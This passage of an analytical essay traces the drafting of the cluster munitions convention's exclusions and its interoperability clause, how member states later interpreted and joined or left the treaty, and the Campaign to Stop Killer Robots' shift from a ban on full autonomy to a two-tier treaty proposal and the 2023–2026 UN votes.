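About 15 governments, mostly American allies, disliked the method. France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Britain argued in Vienna that the treaty should spare accurate and reliable weapons, and they cited the Red Cross, which had long complained of "inaccurate and unreliable" submunitions. The Red Cross replied that it had been describing nearly every cluster munition ever used, not setting a standard that some might pass. The coalition had put the same two adjectives in its own call that spring, to satisfy members who preferred a narrower target, so it also risked having its criticism of the weapons used as a test for exempting some of them.

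### The five conditions

The negotiators met in Dublin in May 2008 and eventually filled the last blank with what is now Article 2(2)(c). A weapon that releases explosive submunitions escapes the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each can detect and attack a single target.
4. Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it fails to explode.
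5. Each also deactivates itself electronically, for example when its battery runs down.

The first three conditions deal with the area the weapon covers, and the last two with the duds it leaves behind. A weapon that fails any of the five is illegal.

Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell qualifies for exclusion from the ban. It releases two submunitions, which search the ground below with sensors and fire at a vehicle. The French F.1 artillery shell, which Borrie (2009) describes in *Unacceptable Harm*, does not qualify. It spreads 63 submunitions of 244 grams each over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres. Their self-destruct mechanism might have exempted the shell under several of the proposals in Dublin, but the F.1 carries more than six times the permitted number of submunitions, and each has about a sixteenth of the required weight. France withdrew the F.1 from service when it signed the treaty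 and said it would destroy its stock.

A standard 155 mm shell weighs about 45 kilograms, and nine submunitions of more than four kilograms each would use up most of that, even without the casing. In practice, an artillery shell that meets the weight condition can hold only a few. A second weight limit narrows the ban itself. The treaty defines cluster munitions as weapons whose submunitions weigh less than 20 kilograms, which excludes France's APACHE anti-runway missile. France had pressed hard for an upper limit for this reason.

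### Who argued what in Dublin

Delegates debated the paragraph in full session on 26 May, and the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) gives each speaker's position. The draft then had four of the five conditions. Norway wanted to add the fifth, the minimum weight, and France, Sweden and the Red Cross supported it. The Red Cross's reason was that it would stop manufacturers from making up for a limit on numbers in some other way.

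Spain called the limit on the number of submunitions an "arbitrary figure". It wanted the conference to judge a weapon by its effects within the target area and said the draft favoured one technology over others. Slovakia complained that the conditions singled out "electronic" self-destruction. Finland thought limits on number and weight ignored what future weapons might do.

These objections tended to match the arsenals of the countries raising them. Spain had the MAT-120, a mortar bomb with electronic safeguards that the draft would ban, and Slovakia produced a submunition with a mechanical self-destruct device. Germany, which was content with the approach, asked only for clearer wording to protect weapons that strike a single target. Still, Spain was right that the line between nine and ten submunitions does not separate safe weapons from dangerous ones. Several countries with no weapons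 to protect said they shared its doubts, including Costa Rica, which wanted no exclusion at all.

Britain gave the best answer when it warned of the trouble that would follow if each state decided which of its own systems were legal. Governments had already done this with anti-vehicle mines, certifying their own stocks under a test of what a mine was "designed" to do. Anyone can count the submunitions in a shell and weigh one. An arbitrary numerical threshold will include or exclude a few weapons for no good reason, but it leaves governments much less room for interpretation.

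Costa Rica, Mexico, Honduras, Burkina Faso and others asked the conference to delete paragraph (c). Jamaica was not convinced that any cluster munition caused "acceptable" harm. Laos, where American bombing in the 1960s and 1970s left vast numbers of submunitions, wanted specific evidence that the excluded weapons would be safe. Austria objected that the draft set abstract criteria without knowing what future weapons would do. Nobody really answered these objections. Field evidence had defeated the case for exempting the M85, but the sensor-guided weapons were exempted largely because of their design. The reversed burden of proof was therefore stricter for older weapons with a record of use than for new ones that had not been tested in the field.

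The coalition's speaker supported deleting the paragraph, but said that if it stayed, its conditions must be clear, objective and cumulative. The coalition's experts had spent the previous week in smaller meetings, rebutting one proposed exclusion after another. They believed refusing to discuss the paragraph at all would leave the discussion to governments that wanted more exemptions.

This was hard to explain to the campaigners outside the room, who were working under a banner that promised no exceptions. Many had spent months encouraging African and Latin American delegations to hold out for a total ban, and they now heard that their own negotiators regarded an exclusion as a triumph. Moyes and Nash faced an angry meeting. The coalition held together, and the angriest charge, that its leaders had given away too much, looks weak given the list of weapons the text banned. The leaders had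 not hidden their approach either. Moyes had explained it to the coalition's delegation before the week began, and the coalition had published its comments on the draft treaty, but the banner still promised more than the negotiators expected to win.

The coalition and its allies kept any transition period out of the final text. Germany, Slovakia and Switzerland had proposed letting members keep using banned weapons until they had replacements. Nearly 60 delegations spoke against the proposal in a single morning.

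### Fighting alongside the United States

The United States stayed away from the talks but influenced them considerably through its allies. The draft copied a clause from the landmine treaty that forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. If a Canadian officer in a joint headquarters called for air support and an American pilot responded with a cluster bomb, the officer might have committed a crime under Canadian law. Diplomats called this the problem of interoperability.

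American officials argued hard, and sometimes absurdly, that the treaty would hinder joint operations with its members. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) quotes Stephen Mull of the State Department, who told reporters during the conference that the draft would stop American warships from joining treaty members in disaster relief, because most units had cluster munitions in their inventory. His claim puzzled officials from other NATO countries.

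In his later thesis, Borrie tentatively argues that Washington built up the issue to slow the treaty down. He points to leaked cables showing that Ireland, as host, repeatedly asked for wording that would satisfy the Americans and had received none by 8 May. This is suggestive, but a government that opposes a treaty has little reason to help draft it. The allies also had real reason to worry, because some of them depended on American fire support and could not choose what the Americans fired.

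Christine Schraner Burgener, the Swiss ambassador who ran the negotiations on joint operations, held most of them in a small room with no more than 22 people. Military lawyers from Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain did much of the talking. MacKay had kept his sessions on the definition open to everyone, so a government that wanted an exemption had to defend it in front of Lebanon, Zambia and the coalition's experts. Far fewer critics heard the arguments in Schraner Burgener's sessions, and the resulting provision was more favorable to the governments that had asked for it.

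Britain also wanted a clause that let treaty members host foreign forces engaged in banned activities, since the United States probably kept cluster munitions at bases on British territory. Many delegations saw this as a loophole. Britain dropped the demand on the night of 27 May.

The settlement, Article 21, requires members to encourage other states to join and to make their best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Its third paragraph allows members and their soldiers, "notwithstanding" the treaty's prohibitions, to "engage in military cooperation and operations" with states that might use the weapons. Under the fourth, a member still may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons itself, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is exclusively its own.

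The next day the coalition's leaders tried to replace "notwithstanding" with "without prejudice to", to make clear that the prohibitions took precedence. They also wanted the paragraph to qualify only the ban on assistance. Canada's chief negotiator, Earl Turcotte, told them that the existing text was non-negotiable. The conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, refused to reopen it because he feared losing agreement on the whole package. Minutes later he reopened a different article to add the word "strongly" for Lebanon, but only after Britain had agreed.

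The coalition complained that a closed group had written the article and that it could let governments evade the treaty's purpose. The allies replied that they could not have joined the treaty without the article. Nobody can check this claim, because no one tested it by refusing them the article. Britain joined without the clause on foreign bases that it had called essential, so at least one firm demand was negotiable. Canada's refusal to compromise on the last afternoon is better evidence that it would not have signed without some protection for soldiers.

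### Why Britain changed sides

Britain was one of the main defenders of exemptions when the Dublin negotiations opened, but it supported the ban by the end. On the opening day, *The Times* published a letter from retired British generals urging the government to give up its remaining stocks. Two days later, the prime minister's spokesman said that Gordon Brown had told the negotiators to work intensively for a ban on cluster bombs that cause unacceptable harm, and had asked the Ministry of Defence to review the remaining stocks. The delegation kept pushing to exempt the M73, a submunition fired in rockets from attack helicopters. On 28 May, Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those in service.

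Petrova explains the change through what she calls rhetorical entrapment and normative enticement. British ministers had defended their weapons on humanitarian grounds, so they had to respond when campaigners showed that the weapons failed by that standard. They also stood to gain praise as leaders if they gave way. Borrie's account fits this fairly well. He thinks Brown's first statement settled the matter, because a prime minister who had publicly backed the talks could hardly walk out of them. In his view, the delegation spent the second week getting the best terms it could.

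The terms were fairly good for Britain. The treaty excludes munitions for air defence, at Britain's insistence, and its wording on rockets does not ban the launch system that had carried the M73. Article 21 protects British soldiers in American-led operations. Britain may have wanted to sign out of shame and the hope of credit, but it had also made signing easier for itself.

### How members read Article 21

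The treaty lets each member write its own criminal law, and members have interpreted the word "notwithstanding" differently. Under New Zealand's 2009 act, soldiers commit no offence "merely by engaging" in operations with forces that can use cluster munitions. A soldier who deliberately helped with a cluster strike would be doing more than that, so the ban on assistance would presumably still apply.

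Canada's Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act of 2014 goes much further. In joint operations with a state outside the treaty, Section 11 lets Canadian personnel direct or authorise activities that may involve that state's forces using cluster munitions. They may expressly request such use, provided the choice of weapon is not exclusively Canada's. They may also acquire or possess the weapons while attached to those forces.

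The government could point to the fourth paragraph of Article 21, which forbids a member from requesting the use of cluster munitions only when it alone controls the choice of munitions, and so seems to permit other requests. But the second paragraph requires members to make their best efforts to discourage the use of cluster munitions, and it is hard to see how a commander could do that while requesting a cluster strike. Canada read a clause about the risk of accidental complicity as permission for deliberate help. Turcotte, who had drawn the red line in Dublin, became one of the bill's best-known critics.

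#### American shells for Ukraine

In July 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine artillery shells that scatter submunitions. Neither country has joined the treaty banning cluster munitions. Russia hasn't either, and it had used them in Ukraine from the start of its invasion. Some of the American shells reportedly came from a depot in Germany, which is a member. If so, Germany may have broken the treaty by letting them cross its territory.

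The convention does not mention transit. It bans "transfer", which it defines as the movement of the weapons into or out of a country "in addition to" the handover of ownership and control. This can be read as requiring both elements. The shells crossed Germany, but ownership passed from the United States to Ukraine.

In Dublin the coalition told the conference that all states clearly understood "transfer" to include transit. The official record gives this little support. Jim Burke, the Irish officer who handled the definition of "transfer", had just reported that states could not agree on one. Germany, the next delegation to speak after the coalition, said it was generally happy with the proposed definitions and did not mention transit.

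The ban on assistance is a stronger argument against Germany, because a country that lets a shipment through is helping to deliver it. Article 21 is a weak defence, since supplying Ukraine is not obviously a joint military operation. Germany's better defence may be that its agreements with the United States leave it without jurisdiction over American bases. This is also why it worried less than Britain about the clause on hosting. This defence might cover shells in a depot, but it is less convincing once they are on a German road or railway. The negotiators left the point vague so that they could finish, and no court has ruled on it.

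### Who joined and who stayed out

The 107 states in Dublin adopted the treaty by consensus, and 95 had signed it by the end of that year. In March 2025 it had 111 members, about 50 fewer than the landmine treaty. Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, all of which own cluster munitions, stayed out of the negotiations and have not joined. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* gave the weapons' continuing military usefulness as a reason for the United States to stay out.

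Some governments took part in the talks but didn't join the treaty. Finland argued in Dublin for an exclusion without limits on number or weight, did not get it, and never signed. Germany, France and Sweden, whose sensor-guided weapons the treaty excludes, all joined. This is what one would expect if the exclusion won their support, though each also gave up weapons it had tried to keep. Japan joined too, although it had declined to endorse the goal in Oslo and had briefed American officials on how to lobby its own parliament against the talks.

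#### The weaker protocol of 2011

The CCW's members had begun their own talks on cluster munitions in 2007, mainly because the Oslo process was under way. The United States kept pursuing a CCW protocol after the Oslo treaty was complete. The draft that reached the November 2011 review conference would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones under certain conditions. More than 50 states, most of them members of the Oslo treaty, said they would not join a consensus on the draft, and the talks ended without a protocol.

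The consensus rule had usually worked against supporters of a ban, but this time they used it themselves. They had a serious argument that states would otherwise be writing into law that the weapons were acceptable, three years after more than a hundred governments had agreed that they were not. The landmine campaign had made the same objection to the 1996 mine protocol.

The refusal also meant losing a protocol that might have removed the oldest and least reliable cluster munitions from the stockpiles of countries outside the treaty. The treaty itself does not affect those stockpiles. How much the protocol would have removed depends on whether Russia, China and the others would have ratified it, and on how many of the old weapons they meant to scrap anyway. The landmine case suggests that a weak rule for the large powers can exist beside a strong one for everyone else. The 1996 landmine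 protocol still binds the five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty, whereas cluster munitions have no such weaker rule.

#### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania was one of 25 governments that publicly called for action on cluster munitions in November 2006, before the Oslo talks began. In July 2024 its parliament voted to leave the treaty. The withdrawal, the first from the treaty, took effect on 6 March 2025. The government cited the threat from Russia and said the country should not deny itself any weapon that might help defend it.

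The exclusions can't be credited for the cluster munitions treaty losing only one member while the landmine treaty lost five. Four of those five, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, had never joined the cluster munitions treaty. The exclusions also didn't help to keep Lithuania in. They cover expensive weapons that target single vehicles, while a small country that expects a large invasion may want cheap shells that cover a wide area. Article 21 already let Lithuania fight beside American troops who had such shells, though not fire them itself.

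#### The review conference in Laos

Members held their third review conference in Vientiane from 14 to 18 September 2026. Xinhua's *3rd cluster munitions review conference opens in Laos* (2026) reported that Laos, the host, is one of the countries most affected by cluster munitions. The conference produced a new five-year action plan, which covers climate and the environment in more depth than earlier plans, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026).

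Heng Ratana, the head of Cambodia's mine action centre, says in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) that the conference also strongly condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone. He accused Thailand, which is outside the treaty, of firing six to seven million submunitions into Cambodia and affecting 349 villages. He speaks for one side in that conflict, and his figures need independent confirmation. The types he listed included the M85.

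## Killer robots: from a ban on full autonomy to prohibitions and regulations

Several leaders of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, including Jody Williams, Stephen Goose, Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London on 23 April 2013. They wanted governments to agree a complete, pre-emptive ban on developing, making or using fully autonomous weapons. The campaign's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) described these as weapons that could select and attack targets "without any human intervention". By 2024 the campaign had widened its demand to a treaty covering every weapon that picks its target from sensor data, but it wanted to ban only some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

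### A ban on weapons that did not yet exist

Goose told Inter Press Service that he expected the new coalition to work much like the earlier ones (*Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Will Sidestep Landmines*, 2013). But the earlier campaigns had started with a weapon that anyone could recognize by sight, while this one first had to define its target. It took its definition from *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

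The definition of a fully autonomous weapon depends on what people do once the weapon is running. With a human "in the loop", the weapon fires only on command. With a human "on the loop", it selects targets and fires by itself, but a supervisor can override it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if humans were out of the loop, or if their supervision was so limited that they were effectively out of it.

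By that test, some weapons already in service looked close to full autonomy. Since 1980 American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself. Israel's Iron Dome recommends a response to an incoming rocket, and its operator has to decide almost instantly whether to fire. Human Rights Watch called such defences "automatic" rather than autonomous, using a distinction drawn by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. He said an automatic machine follows a programmed sequence in a structured setting, whereas an autonomous one uses its sensors to adjust to an open setting. Human Rights Watch also thought that stationary weapons aimed at munitions put civilians in less danger.

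The Harpy was harder to leave out. This Israeli drone flies to a patrol area, searches for hostile radar and destroys what it finds. Human Rights Watch listed it among the precursors and said that humans still controlled the use of lethal force in all of them, but its description of the Harpy included no human decision between launch and strike. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, the political scientists who compared disarmament campaigns, count the Harpy as a fully autonomous weapon already in operation.

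There were also political reasons for leaving existing weapons aside. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's first coordinator, wrote in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) that participants at the founding conference accepted that missile defences on ships were useful. Goose told them it was "both a disadvantage and a big advantage" that fully autonomous weapons did not really exist yet. He could find no government with an explicit policy of pursuing them, and the Pentagon had just adopted a directive to hold off on acquiring them for the time being. A government could therefore support the ban without giving up any weapons it already had.

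The participants put off defining the weapons, reasoning that negotiators usually settle definitions last. They also worried that any definition would seem to approve the weapons it left out. The landmine campaign had raised the same objection to the 1996 mine protocol. They decided not to call for a ban on armed drones, because a person still chose a drone's targets. Earlier critics had often treated drones and autonomous weapons as a single issue, and a writer at Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, thought *Losing Humanity* had made the case much sharper by separating them.

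### What governments thought they were supporting

Pakistan backed the ban within six weeks of the campaign's launch. By March 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020) listed thirty supporters, with Austria the only European Union member among them. At the CCW's April 2018 meeting, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States had rejected negotiations on new law (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018).

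China joined the list at that meeting, but its delegation said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

China's definition narrowed its commitment even further. Lawfare noted that a Chinese position paper from a few days earlier described autonomous weapons as impossible to stop once started. In a working paper published by the United Nations (2022), China listed five basic characteristics of an "unacceptable" system. It had to be lethal, free of human control throughout its task, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would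 hardly restrict China.

One weakness of the 2013 demand for a ban on fully autonomous weapons was the word "fully", which sets a threshold that a government can raise until no real weapon reaches it. According to a United Nations summary of the 2018 talks, delegates were still discussing whether such weapons existed and whether the definition should include the lack of a "stop button". The campaign's thirty supporters had agreed to a ban without necessarily agreeing on which weapons it would cover.

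### From full autonomy to meaningful human control

In March 2019 the campaign was still defending a single, absolute ban. In *Statement on Options for Future Work*, Wareham told CCW delegates that such a ban would be easier to enforce than "a complex series of rules and regulations" and would leave fewer cases to judge individually. She now described the weapons to be banned as those that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control", a less strict test than having no human intervention at all.

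Eight months later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots proposed a treaty with many regulations. *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), drafted by Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, applied to all weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor inputs, where sensor processing rather than a person determines which object to attack. The campaign chose this broad scope so that troubling technology would not escape regulation.

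The proposal had three parts. The first was a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The second was a ban on weapons that by their nature lack such control, for example because they have become too complex for their users to understand. The campaign added that the treaty "could" also ban weapons that target people, even if those weapons were under human control. The third was a set of positive obligations requiring states to make sure that people keep control of every other weapon the treaty covers.

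Docherty broke meaningful human control into components. Operators need to understand the weapon and its surroundings and have time to think. The weapon should be predictable and reliable, pass on relevant information and let a person intervene after activation. Commanders can also limit where it operates, for how long and against what kinds of target. No single component is sufficient, and the campaign let negotiators decide which to require. In a later commentary, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) said it preferred "control" to "judgment" or "intervention" because those words imply a weaker role for people. It used "meaningful" to rule out purely nominal control.

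| Date | Object | What the campaign asked for | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Fully autonomous weapons | A ban on development, production and use | 30 to 33 at the founding conference |
| November 2019 | Weapons that select and engage targets from sensor data | A ban on those that inherently lack meaningful human control, and possibly on those that target people; duties for the rest | more than 130 |
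| 2021 | Weapons that detect and apply force to targets from sensor data | A ban on both of those groups; duties for the rest | more than 180 |
| 2024 | The same | The same bans, with fuller duties on design, development and use | more than 250 |

Diplomats call this combination of prohibitions and regulations the two-tier approach. It meant the campaign no longer had to argue that the Phalanx was automatic rather than autonomous. The gun falls within the treaty, and a navy may keep it if sailors control it properly. Read literally, the definition might even include an anti-vehicle mine with a magnetic sensor. A government can't escape such rules by insisting that its weapon is not fully autonomous.

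But the treaty would now affect weapons that governments already owned, so they could no longer support it without giving something up. It would also require the case-by-case judgements that Wareham had warned about in March. The campaign did not present the change as a concession. Docherty's paper said that the prohibitions and obligations together would "effectively" ban fully autonomous weapons. That same month, Wareham's *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* still asked the CCW's members for a "ban treaty".

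### The Red Cross position

The ICRC had urged governments since 2015 to agree on limits, without saying that these had to be new law. On 12 May 2021 it recommended binding rules with much the same structure as the campaign's. It proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those "designed or used to apply force against persons". The rest would be regulated through limits on their targets, how long and over what area they operate, and the situations in which they are used, and people would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

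Some of the suggested limits were stricter than any the campaign had specified. One would restrict the weapons to targets that are military by nature, and another to places with no civilians present. The ICRC also treated autonomous weapons as already in existence. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, its president, Maurer, told diplomats that armed forces were using them in limited circumstances, such as defending warships from missiles.

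The campaign welcomed the ICRC's position at once. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, Conboy wrote on the campaign's behalf that the position "provides a structure for a future legal treaty". *Stopping Killer Robots*, the campaign's guide for policymakers, cites the ICRC's call for a treaty. It also puts weapons that target people first among those to prohibit, where the 2019 paper had only said that a treaty could ban them. The ICRC may have helped to firm up that part of the demand, but Moyes had already proposed it in August 2019.

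The ICRC probably contributed most through its standing with governments. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Defense One (2021) that many states were likely to follow its lead. He thought its position drew on both the advocacy groups and the American government, which preferred to rely on the existing laws of war. He also expected the argument to turn to the meaning of words such as "unpredictable". The ICRC's phrase "inaccurate and unreliable" had caused a similar argument in the talks on cluster munitions. The ICRC (2026) was still recommending the same two prohibitions in March.

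### One weapon under three rules

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. An army might have one that uses software to compare the shapes and heat patterns below with a stored profile, and dives on whatever matches.

The ban proposed in 2013 would cover a weapon that attacks without an operator's approval, even one that hunts only tanks, over empty desert, for twenty minutes. It would not cover a weapon whose operator has to approve each strike. A weapon that attacks without approval but lets an operator cancel a strike is harder to classify. An operator who has a minute to look at the picture is probably supervising the weapon, but if the operator has only two seconds, Human Rights Watch would probably have treated it as fully autonomous.

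Under the two-tier approach, the version that finds and attacks tanks on its own falls within the treaty but may be lawful. Its user would need to understand how it recognises a tank, know what else is in the area, and limit where and for how long it flies. In October 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) had wanted a human being to make every decision to use violent force against another human being, which would seem to protect a tank's crew. The two-tier approach depends instead on what the sensors are meant to detect, and Maurer gave tanks as an example of a target the rules could allow.

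Now suppose the army loads a profile for troop trucks and sends the munition over a town for several hours. Maurer described a similar case, in which a weapon mistakes civilian buses for soldiers' transport and starts striking every bus across a wide area. A user who can't foresee which vehicles the weapon will hit doesn't have meaningful control over it, so the two-tier approach would prohibit that use, even though the same munition was lawful over the desert.

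A government might prefer to ban only weapons that target people. That ban would allow both the tank profile and the truck profile, and only the general laws of war would restrict their use.

| Loitering munition | 2013 ban | Two-tier approach | Ban on targeting people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each strike | Allowed | Outside the definition | Allowed |
| Hunts tanks on its own, briefly, over empty desert | Banned | Allowed, with duties | Allowed |
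| Hunts trucks on its own, for hours, over a town | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Hunts people on its own, briefly, in a small area | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The 2013 ban looks strictest only under the campaign's own definition of full autonomy. China's definition, which requires five characteristics, would exempt any weapon with an off switch, whatever its targets. The narrower ban on targeting people would leave a gap much like the one the Mine Ban Treaty left for anti-vehicle mines, since a bus full of civilians can match a weapon's target profile for vehicles. It might also be harder to enforce, because an army could change a weapon's software to make it target people instead of vehicles.

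The ICRC's proposal would avoid the landmine treaty's dispute over the word "designed", because "designed or used" would also cover a weapon that an army uses against people, whatever its maker intended. Taken literally, though, "used to apply force against persons" might also cover an attack on a crewed tank. The ICRC's 2026 wording, which refers to targeting humans "directly", makes that reading less likely.

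### Rosert and Sauer's criticism

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against killer robots with earlier ones against landmines and blinding lasers and concluded that it had borrowed too much from them. Mines and lasers cause injuries that people can easily picture, but autonomy causes no distinctive injury, because a missile does the same damage whether a person or a computer chose the target. The campaign also had no photographs of victims or casualty figures.

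Rosert and Sauer's most basic objection was that autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any weapon, not a category of weapon. A weapon may be autonomous in some tasks and not in others, and an autonomous drone can look the same from the outside as a remote-controlled one. Campaigners stigmatise a weapon by drawing a clear line between it and acceptable ones, and Rosert and Sauer doubted that anyone could draw such a line for autonomy. The name "killer robots" attracted attention, but it made the subject sound like science fiction, which helped opponents argue that a ban was premature.

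They also thought the campaign relied too heavily on the argument that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that this argument would make the weapons acceptable once machines could tell the difference. The campaign's founders had seen this problem. Nash reported from a 2013 workshop that they had no wholly compelling answer to the claim that better machines might protect civilians, and Goose predicted that the moral argument would matter most. Even so, the launch statement's list of concerns began with robots' lack of human judgement and inability to distinguish adequately between soldiers and civilians.

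Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes:

1. The campaign should argue mainly from human dignity, which better technology can't restore.
2. It should ask for a positive duty of human control rather than a ban.
3. It should stay in the CCW and press for majority voting there, since too few influential states were ready to lead a process elsewhere.

The campaign has done much of what the first two suggest. In its 2024 submission, it says weapons that target people would be unacceptable even under meaningful human control, because they "reduce people to objects". The 2019 paper already included the duty of human control, as Rosert and Sauer acknowledged, so their criticism on that point was partly about a demand the campaign had begun to move away from. But the campaign kept its prohibitions alongside the duty. Docherty's paper argued that absolute prohibitions create a strong stigma and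 are easier to monitor, and a duty to maintain control would probably do less to shame a government.

On the third point, the campaign did the opposite. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* says that a treaty can't make progress in the CCW because not all of its members want one, and asks for a mandate from the General Assembly instead. Rosert and Sauer are right that the convention's text doesn't plainly require consensus, but the governments that benefit from consensus decision-making would presumably use it to block any move to end it.

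The campaign's closest thing to a general reply was a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic. Some governments had said that such new and fast-changing technology would complicate a treaty. In response, the report identified a legal or policy precedent for each element of the proposed treaty, according to the clinic's *Shared Concerns, Desire for Human Control Should Spur Regulation*. These precedents are a good answer to anyone who thinks the treaty would be impossible to write, but they don't explain how to build public pressure without visible victims, which was the harder part of the criticism. The clinic's later guide for campaigners, *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), recommends adapting the methods of humanitarian disarmament while preserving its fundamental principles.

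### Policing, borders and "digital dehumanisation"

The campaign now has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. In 2013, nine organisations sat on its steering committee, most from the disarmament and peace movements. Five of the nine remain on today's committee of twelve: Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Article 36, Mines Action Canada and PAX (formerly IKV Pax Christi). The newcomers include Amnesty International and Privacy International, which campaigns against government surveillance. Human Rights Watch stopped coordinating the campaign in 2021.

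Over the same years the campaign's concerns spread beyond war. Participants had raised policing at the founding conference, mainly because a treaty that applied only in armed conflict would let a government use a banned weapon and say it was enforcing the law. The 2019 paper dealt with this by applying its general duty to any "use of force". The campaign's present goals mention policing and border control, and include countering "digital dehumanisation", its term for machines turning people into data to sense, sort and act on.

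This wider agenda gave the campaign an argument that doesn't depend on how accurate the weapons are. It also partly made up for the lack of victims, since the campaign could point to automated decisions that already harm marginalised groups. It gave organisations like Privacy International a reason to take part, too. It is hard to tell how much the agenda contributed to the growth in membership, because the coalition already had more than 130 members in 2019, when its statements were still mostly about war.

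The drawbacks are harder to document. Police and border forces usually answer to different ministries from armies, so a treaty that covered them would bring in officials who had taken no part in years of arms control talks. Docherty noted that human rights law and the law of war treat the use of force somewhat differently, and that a treaty might have to allow for this. The campaign also says it wants to challenge inequalities and oppressions that technology reproduces. No weapons treaty could achieve that, and the aim makes it harder to say when the campaign has succeeded. The campaign has limited these problems by keeping most of its wider concerns out of its treaty demand. The 2024 submission mentions policing and borders among the reasons for a treaty, but it proposes rules only for weapons.

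Even the wider demand may not cover a practice that the campaign considers closely related to autonomous weapons. Its 2024 submission cites reports that Israel used computer systems to help choose targets in Gaza, but acknowledges that these systems are not autonomous weapons. If a program proposes a target and an officer approves it after a few seconds, a human has technically approved the strike, so the weapon falls outside the campaign's definition. Moyes reported the same worry from his 2013 workshop, where participants doubted that someone who presses a fire button whenever a red light comes on adds much to the decision. The general duty proposed in 2019 might cover the officer's brief approval because it applied to every use of force, but the 2024 submission limits the treaty to weapons that strike without direct human approval.

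## Killer robots: majority support and the consensus rule, 2023–2026

Every year from 2023 to 2026, more than 150 states voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution on autonomous weapons. None of these votes could start treaty negotiations in the CCW, where any of the 128 members can block a decision. When the members met in November 2026, most wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, but they settled for two more years of work on an "instrument" that may be voluntary.

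### What the General Assembly voted for

The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each resolution before the full Assembly does. The table gives the committee votes.

| Date | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of states | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | Informal consultations in New York the next year | 161 | 3 | 13 |
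| November 2025 | Completion of the CCW experts' draft elements, with a view to future negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 29 October 2026 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals hardly changed as the request grew from a report to negotiations. This doesn't mean that 163 states wanted a strict treaty. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the 2026 text called for "an instrument", which need not be binding. The text also left the negotiations to the CCW, so a government could vote yes knowing that another state would probably block them. Small differences between the totals mean even less. The 2023 resolution won 164 votes in committee but only 152 in the full Assembly seven weeks later, with the same wording.

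Only Russia and Belarus voted against all four texts. The United States voted for the first two and against the last two. The votes alone are not enough to tell whether it objected to the stronger wording or changed its position because a new president took office in January 2025.

More specific requests had fewer supporters. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that had said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Of these, 66 belonged to the CCW, just over half its members. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. At the conference, about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The counts come from different lists, so they don't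 measure the decline precisely, but they suggest that much of the support was for talks in general.

### The September report

The CCW's expert group had been drafting its elements since 2024 under a Dutch chair, who revised the text between sessions. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already good enough to start negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations transcript, 2026).

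Its most useful result was an agreed description of the weapons. An earlier version, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026), a Swiss newspaper report, describes the September agreement in nearly the same terms. Because of the word "can", a weapon able to attack by itself would seem to fit the description even while someone is supervising it.

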